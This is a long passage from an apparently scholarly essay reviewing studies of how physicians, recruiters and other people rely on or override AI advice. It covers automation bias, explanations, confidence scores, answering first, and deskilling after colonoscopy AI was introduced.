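People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends partly on the alternative, and some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task without feedback, 88 percent of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

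The type of task may also matter. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. This may reflect friends' better knowledge of their taste rather than aversion to algorithms. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others but resist them when deciding for themselves. This fits the matchmaking task but not the photograph task, in which people guessed a stranger's weight to win a bonus for themselves. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally, and that many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

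Expertise seems to reduce reliance on advice, whether it comes from people or algorithms. Logg and colleagues had 70 national security professionals and 301 lay people estimate a weight and make three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals relied little on either kind of advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. Three forecasts are a small sample for judging accuracy, and the groups differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay people.

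None of this explains why the students in the flight simulator followed an aid they knew made mistakes. The most likely reason is that checking it took effort. The students had to check the gauges while steering, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to make their own forecasts even if they bet on the model's, so rejecting the model took no extra work. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both experts and novices become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention. But competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence of automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

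### Why the rate of reliance says little

It is tempting to measure misplaced reliance by counting how often people follow a machine. Suppose an algorithm is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person follows it on 80 and overrides it on 20. The result depends on which cases the person chooses:

| Cases the person follows | Right when following | Right when overriding | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
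| 80 at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| The 80 that the algorithm gets right | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All 20 that it gets wrong and 60 that it gets right | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If an algorithm is 80 percent accurate on two-choice questions, a person who always follows it can expect to get 80 out of 100 right. A person who follows it only 80 percent of the time, to match its accuracy, and has no idea which answers to doubt can expect to get 12 fewer right.

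Two separate rates are more informative. Let c be the share of the algorithm's correct answers that the person follows, w the share of its wrong answers that the person follows, and A the algorithm's accuracy. The pair's accuracy is then

A × c + (1 − A) × (1 − w)

Suppose a machine is right 80 percent of the time and a person accepts its advice in 80 percent of cases, chosen at random. The person then accepts 80 percent of the correct advice and rejects 20 percent of the wrong advice. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, the pair is right in 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent, of cases. Automation bias makes people accept too much wrong advice, and algorithm aversion makes them reject too much correct advice. The same person can do both, and their overall rate of reliance may then look sensible.

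Even these rates count agreement as reliance. A doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone has not relied on the software, so researchers need to know what the doctor thought beforehand. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study of cancer specialists, separates errors by whether the AI was right and whether the doctor initially agreed with it. An error in a "true conflict", where the doctor initially disagrees with a correct AI, means the doctor relied on it too little. An error in a "false conflict", where the doctor initially disagrees with an incorrect AI, means the doctor relied on it too much.

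Another team's 2024 *Reply to* a critique by Rosenbacke and colleagues gives figures for 359 true conflicts. Some physicians rejected good advice, and the final diagnosis was wrong in 170 of these cases, or 47 percent, even though physicians had seen the AI's diagnosis. Others accepted bad advice. The best-performing physicians made 38 wrong diagnoses with AI support, compared with 26 without it, so at least 12 of their correct diagnoses became wrong.

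### Physicians with wrong advice

Radiologists can follow a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is in the image they are reading. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

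Experience helped these radiologists resist bad advice, and it made the national security professionals slow to accept good advice. But experience does not protect people reliably. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in one study experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Bad advice can also leave professionals worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI recommendations helped greatly, but wrong ones reduced accuracy to significantly below its level without AI.

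Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would correct an AI after seeing their patients' outcomes. Their two experiments had 105 and 118 participants, all users of an online survey platform who said they worked as doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

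Afterwards, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
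| "High sensitivity" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

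The largest error was to rate a useless drug at 47 even for patients who supposedly had low sensitivity to it, and the labels do not explain this. Vinas and colleagues attribute it to an "illusion of causality", which tends to arise when people often give a treatment and patients often recover. In both experiments, the ratings for the "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among patients who received the drug, as if the physicians had ignored what happened to those who did not receive it.

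The physicians may have had some reason to trust the labels. They did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it about an unfamiliar disease could have been appropriate. Each physician also had little evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated only about 27 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 "low sensitivity" ones, so the observed difference between the two groups' recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A physician could not rule out a real difference of 20 points from those results alone.

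The belief that the second drug worked is harder to defend. The average physician saw about 34 patients who received it and 26 who did not, and both groups had the same underlying chance of recovery. The standard error of the difference in observed recovery rates is about 12 percentage points, while the physicians' ratings suggest a benefit of more than 40. This comparison is rough, because the scale described 50 as "moderately effective", and physicians may not have meant a difference of 50 percentage points.

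The experiments also cannot show that physicians deferred to the labels because they came from an AI, since no group saw the same labels attributed to another source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users, without describing the classification as coming from an AI.

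## Explanations, confidence scores and answering first as remedies

Designers who want people to catch a machine's mistakes without rejecting its good advice have mostly tried three remedies: explaining the machine's answer, showing a confidence score for it, or making people give their own answer before they see it. The best way to tell whether a remedy improves people's judgment or just makes them follow the machine more often is to look at cases where the machine is wrong.

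### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are supposed to expose bad reasoning. If software labels a book review positive because of the words "brilliant cover", a reader can see that the phrase praises only the cover and reject the label.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it, so blind trust would have produced the same improvement. For their own study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

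Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Groups of about 100 people worked without the AI, with its answer and confidence, or with its answer, confidence and an explanation. For the reviews, most explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments written by a researcher.

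On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, scored 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly change total accuracy on any of the three tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues later found much the same across many experiments.

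The totals conceal that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5 points better when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly alone, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and relied on it less. Thirty percent of the book-review participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11 percent on the LSAT.

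When a researcher rather than the AI chose the phrases to highlight in the beer reviews, more participants found the explanations useful (53 percent, compared with 38 percent), but accuracy did not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after seeing an AI's explanation as well as its answer, but they were right 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent after seeing the answer alone.

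### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal study, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets a person check the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a quotation from a reliable encyclopedia can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but a highlighted sentence of praise cannot confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to complain.

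Someone who can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and who otherwise works the case out alone, has an accuracy of

A + (1 − A) × h

where A is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Together they score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent, so even a very poor AI helps a little if its answers are easy to check.

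Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five, and all five showed synergy. Three of the other 24 also showed synergy, but in those cases people had achieved it without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were published. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues had listed it as lacking synergy.

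*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

Many important decisions can't be checked the way a path through a maze can. A judge cannot check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, however good the explanation. An explanation may still reveal an obvious fault, as when software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld point out that software can be right for the wrong reason, so the diagnosis may still be correct, and the doctor still has to read the scan.

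### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help people decide when to follow the machine and when to rely on themselves. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. A reader who followed the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the usual human accuracy of 82 percent, would get an average of 44.5 right, or 89 percent. People who were shown the AI's answers and confidence also scored 89 percent.

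This calculation assumes that the reviews that were hard for the AI were no harder than average for people. If people also got only 18 of those 25 right, the total would be 42, the same as for the AI alone. A confidence score therefore helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low.

The score also has to be calibrated. The language model that judged the reviews initially gave poorly calibrated scores, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct them. If an AI reports 95 percent confidence on cases where it is right 72 percent of the time, a reader who trusts answers with high scores will accept many wrong ones.

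*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that good confidence scores can change people's trust without improving their decisions. The 72 participants used eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. Some also saw a confidence score, which showed how often the AI was right about similar people. The scores helped participants trust the AI more when it was more reliable, but did not make their predictions more accurate.

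Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors, and their participants had little of it. To help these non-experts, the researchers showed them how often people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000 in the AI's training data. They also told half the participants that the AI did not know the person's marital status. But the AI lost only about one point of accuracy without that fact, so knowing it gave participants little advantage.

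Even perfectly calibrated scores can combine badly with a person's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) showed this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* with a card game played by 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's estimate.

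Suppose the AI gives a 50 percent chance of drawing red from each of two equal-sized piles, one with 60 percent red cards and the other with 40 percent. Its estimates are calibrated because half of all the cards are red. For one group of participants, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that the pile with more red cards tended to look blacker and the other pile redder. These participants would be more confident of red for the pile where it was less likely, and the AI's identical estimates could not correct them.

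When people's first guess was less likely to be right than the alternative, those in two groups without this conflict switched at least 15 percentage points more often than those with it. The comparison is imperfect because the groups saw different selections of cards. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the skewed cards and adjusted the AI's estimates using data on how confident earlier participants had been. This improved final guesses by only about 2 points.

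Seeing an AI's confidence score can also change the self-confidence that people weigh it against. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that this self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence, so an overconfident person becomes worse calibrated if the AI is even more confident.

The hardest errors to catch are those the machine makes with high confidence, because the score then makes the wrong answer look reliable. A record of the machine's past performance may help people catch them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study comparing five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performed. Participants made better decisions when shown how the AI had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not help. The notes on woodpeckers in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way.

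### Answering first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. With an AI, the simplest version is to make people answer before they see its advice, so that they form a view without its influence.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 American crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants answered before seeing its suggestion and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

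| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those meals. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have added nearly 5 points to the total, so participants must have lost most of that gain by doing worse when the AI was right. All three groups scored well below the AI's 75 percent.

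Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so their result is not specific to answering first. They also report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true when a correct answer had to include both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When they scored only the ingredient to remove, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't improved by similar amounts.

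People could easily have caught the AI's mistakes in this experiment by comparing its explanation with the photograph. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and its mistakes always came from missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Yet people who saw the explanation immediately were right only 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they rarely made the comparison.

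### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested answering first with physicians and an AI that gradually failed. The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, after reading that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. The researchers actually set its accuracy at 90 percent in the first block, 60 in the second, 50 in the third and zero in the last. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

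Answering first made no significant difference overall (p = 0.716). Accuracy in the two groups combined fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52 percent and those who saw the AI first scored 65 percent. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, so the people who answered first followed it 48 percent of the time.

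The evidence that answering first did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the 12.5-point difference in the last block is only about one heart sound in ten. That is about 1.75 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, so the AI's wrong answers were not the only change.

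The physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so they had not lost the ability to judge the sounds. But their confidence in those initial answers began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led the physicians to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting.

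Other results on forcing are mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own answer, which favours answering first. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

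### Evidence without a verdict

A fourth possibility is to give people the facts a machine has found but withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind by asking participants to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for an individual person.

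The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower. It got 60.5 percent of these right, while a majority vote of several people got 71.3 percent right. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest produced synergy, raising total accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on these difficult sentences with that of people working alone. People who saw the search results and quotations, but not the verdict, were right 79.3 percent of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent against 61.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the verdict and reasoning scored 84 to 86 percent when the AI was right, but did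 significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than people without help.

Designers hope for this result, because the evidence helped in one kind of case and did no detectable harm in the other. The evidence was also the only one of nine forms of help that significantly improved total accuracy on these sentences, though a p-value of 0.023 is not very strong when researchers test nine alternatives.

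The benefit did not reappear when the researchers repeated the comparison with more experienced participants. Unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen to 82.7 percent, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Jain and colleagues think people no longer needed the help, although the first result may also have been partly luck. Showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together now made people significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

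### What a useful remedy gives the person

The experiments on meals and heart sounds suggest that making people think is worthwhile when they have some way to check the AI's answer. Participants who disagreed with the AI about a meal could compare its list of ingredients with the photograph. The physicians were given only a one-word answer, so if they disagreed with it, they could do little except replay a recording they had already judged. If they believed that the AI was 96 percent accurate, deferring to it was reasonable. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test, but it fits the results on mazes and fact-checking.

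A remedy therefore seems most likely to work if it gives people information about the case that is easier to check than the whole problem is to solve, and if they have a reason to check it. They must also be able to find the right answer after rejecting the machine's. Making an answer more convincing or stating the machine's average accuracy meets none of these conditions.

Showing the patient's earlier blood tests beside the risk score would help the doctor in the emergency department, because she would see that the marker had been high for years. An explanation that listed the software's most influential inputs would put the same marker at the top, where it would look like a good reason to admit him. A confidence score would not reveal the problem either, because the software has no record of his kidney disease.

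## How attention, effort and skill change with use

Most experiments on explanations and forcing test people in a single session, but a hospital may use the same software for years. A hybrid system that passes a test on its first day may perform differently a year later, even with the same software, because the person using it has changed. For example, the radiologists whose hospitals introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs rejected far fewer of its findings in the second year than in the first, so a first-year trial would have measured habits that most of them later gave up.

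### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge explained why a person's contribution may get worse with time. Designers who consider the operator of an industrial plant unreliable will automate as much of the work as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult because almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot attend properly to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

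Taking over from an automated system is difficult for an operator who is out of practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Something has usually gone wrong when a person has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that only someone already controlling the process could do the operator's task.

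Some of these premises have held up better than others. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one, which supports the premise about watching. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looks at three fields where technology is critical and concludes that the technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

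The assumption that machines take the easy work is weaker than it was in 1983. Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed explicit rules, and designers could write rules only for the parts of a job they understood. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment learned from examples and read both hard and easy X-rays. But people can become less attentive and get less practice whichever cases the machine takes.

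### Checking for errors that hardly ever come

A doctor who is supposed to catch the software's errors can fail in three ways. She may try to notice them but lose concentration, which is a failure of *vigilance*. She may decide that checking is not worth the effort. Or she may check carefully but no longer have the skill to see what is wrong. People often confuse these failures, although they need different remedies. A break may restore her attention and a bonus may restore her effort, but she can regain a lost skill only through practice.

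When errors are rare, checking feels pointless even to someone who does it well. Suppose the software in the emergency department is wrong about one patient in 200. The doctor sees 20 patients a shift, spends three minutes checking the software's answer for each, and catches half of its errors. On average, she will catch one error every 20 shifts, after 400 checks that took 20 hours. If the developers improve the software until it is wrong about one patient in 2,000, she will catch one error every 200 shifts, after 200 hours of checking. The better software has an 82 percent chance of making no errors in her first 20 shifts with it.

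The doctor's experience is a poor guide to whether her checks are worthwhile, because she sees much the same long run of correct answers with either version of the software. With the first version, the checks are worth making if catching an error is worth more than 20 hours of a doctor's time, and preventing a missed heart attack plausibly is. With the better version, the threshold rises to 200 hours, and the hospital might reasonably limit checks to the riskiest patients.

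One proposed remedy is to give the operator more errors to find. Bainbridge warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

### Less effort with a better machine

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how a better machine could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either accept the machine's answer or work out the right one. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and careful work always produces one but takes effort that leaves the recruiter with 0.9. If the machine is right 80 percent of the time, accepting its answer is worth only 0.8 on average, so the recruiter does the work. If the machine is right 92 percent of the time, accepting is worth 0.92, so the recruiter accepts, and the pair's accuracy falls from 100 to 92 percent. The recruiter is slightly better off, but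 an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three versions of an AI tool, and the instructions included the accuracy of their version. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

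Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision. Dell'Acqua combined each decision and its rating into a score from 1 (extremely confident and wrong) to 10 (extremely confident and right).

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Score with confidence | Seconds per application | AI's advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 7.1 | 20 | – |
| 75% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 | 53% |
| 85% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 | 74% |
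| 100% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters did better with the AI that was 75 percent accurate than with the one that was 85 percent accurate, but the evidence is thin. The difference in the share of correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Only on the score that includes confidence is the difference close to the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

The times also suggest something different from what the title implies. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI were not significantly quicker than those without any AI, so they did not obviously slacken. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, possibly because the less reliable tool made them more careful. This effect was already fading within the hour, as the extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 8 in the second.

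Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that users of the AI that was right 85 percent of the time would have scored more than ten percentage points higher if they had accepted all its answers. They rejected about 26 percent of its recommendations, and the figures imply that roughly 18 of every 26 rejections were mistakes. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overrode it 15 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time, so more effort might not have helped them much.

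Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected how people worked. Collins is more optimistic about the finding about time. A fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found only a small effect on effort.

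### Emergency doctors who stopped consulting an AI

Consulting a machine also takes effort, and people may stop doing it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a large hospital, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

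Use of the system nevertheless fell from 68 percent to 30 percent over the four weeks. Within shifts, each additional hour also reduced a doctor's odds of opening the software by 28 percent. At that rate, a doctor with a 50 percent chance of opening it at some point in the shift would have about a 12 percent chance six hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the length of a shift is only a rough measure of fatigue. Doctors may also have been busier in later hours, or have had more patients whose care they had already planned. Fatigue within a shift also does not by itself explain the decline from week to week. The doctors may instead have learned how little the system helped them. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were not significantly faster with the system. The doctors kept using it more for radiology consultations, which suggests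 that they used it where they thought it was worth the effort.

Whatever the cause, accurate advice cannot improve decisions if nobody reads it. If the system had helped equally with every patient for whom doctors used it, its total benefit would have fallen by more than half over the course of the trial.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to take the machine away and compare people's work with what they could do before they had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) reports such a comparison for doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed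 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with examinations done without the AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

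This was an observational study, and all four centres adopted the AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors without it. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

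Chance may also have contributed. The decline was largest at the centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the decline, and their combined detection rate had been 37.5 percent before they started using the AI.

On days when the AI was active, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, slightly but not significantly below the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of such AI, because the doctors in them may perform worse without it than they did before they started using it. But a change in the patients or the pace of work could also have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

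Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time had little effect on the results because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a short period. The same reasoning makes it less likely that three months with an AI reduced their skills. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used an AI that detects growths. Such a lapse would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

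A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also suggests that less experienced doctors were affected most in the Polish study, but all 19 doctors in that study were veterans.

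In a reply to critics, the Polish team said its work raised a hypothesis but did not settle it. The team also cited research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills, so the hypothesis is not far-fetched. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation.

Neither colonoscopy study included beginners, who may be harmed more. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from *never-skilling*, in which people fail to develop an ability because the AI does the work they would have learned it from. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants, where operators had learned the process by running it manually but their successors would not have that chance.

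### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills may no longer be needed. In the *Newsweek* article *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

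This is one surgeon's recollection, without figures for patients who had complications in the intervening years, but it describes a real possibility. A skill can lapse safely if people have another way to deal with the failures they once used it for and don't need the skill to notice them. Keyhole surgeons came to meet the first condition as their instruments improved. A pharmacist who can no longer do long division meets both, because calculators rarely give wrong answers and another is usually within reach.

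Doctors still need to be able to search the bowel without help, because the AI misses some adenomas. Even so, a hospital might accept some loss of this skill if the AI were always available and doctors using it found more adenomas than they used to find alone. The Polish centres did not meet these conditions in their first few months with the AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the Polish study in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention when an AI takes over part of a task. Doctors might spend less time scanning each image for growths and more time making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty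 or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

Bainbridge had suggested much the same for industrial plants, where operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift. Operators at one plant seem to have wanted this practice, since they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Practising without AI on real patients can harm them if the doctor misses something the AI would have found. Simulators avoid that risk, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. Systems that rarely need human help may therefore require the most spending on training.

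## Officials and professionals who may override an algorithm

In most laboratory experiments, participants want only to get the answer right, and they don't risk a lawsuit or an election loss if they make a mistake. A judge who overrides a risk score may be trying to keep a teenager out of prison, and may also be thinking about the next election. Field studies can show how officials and professionals use their discretion, but researchers often cannot see what would have happened if the decision had been different.

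### Outcomes that nobody observes

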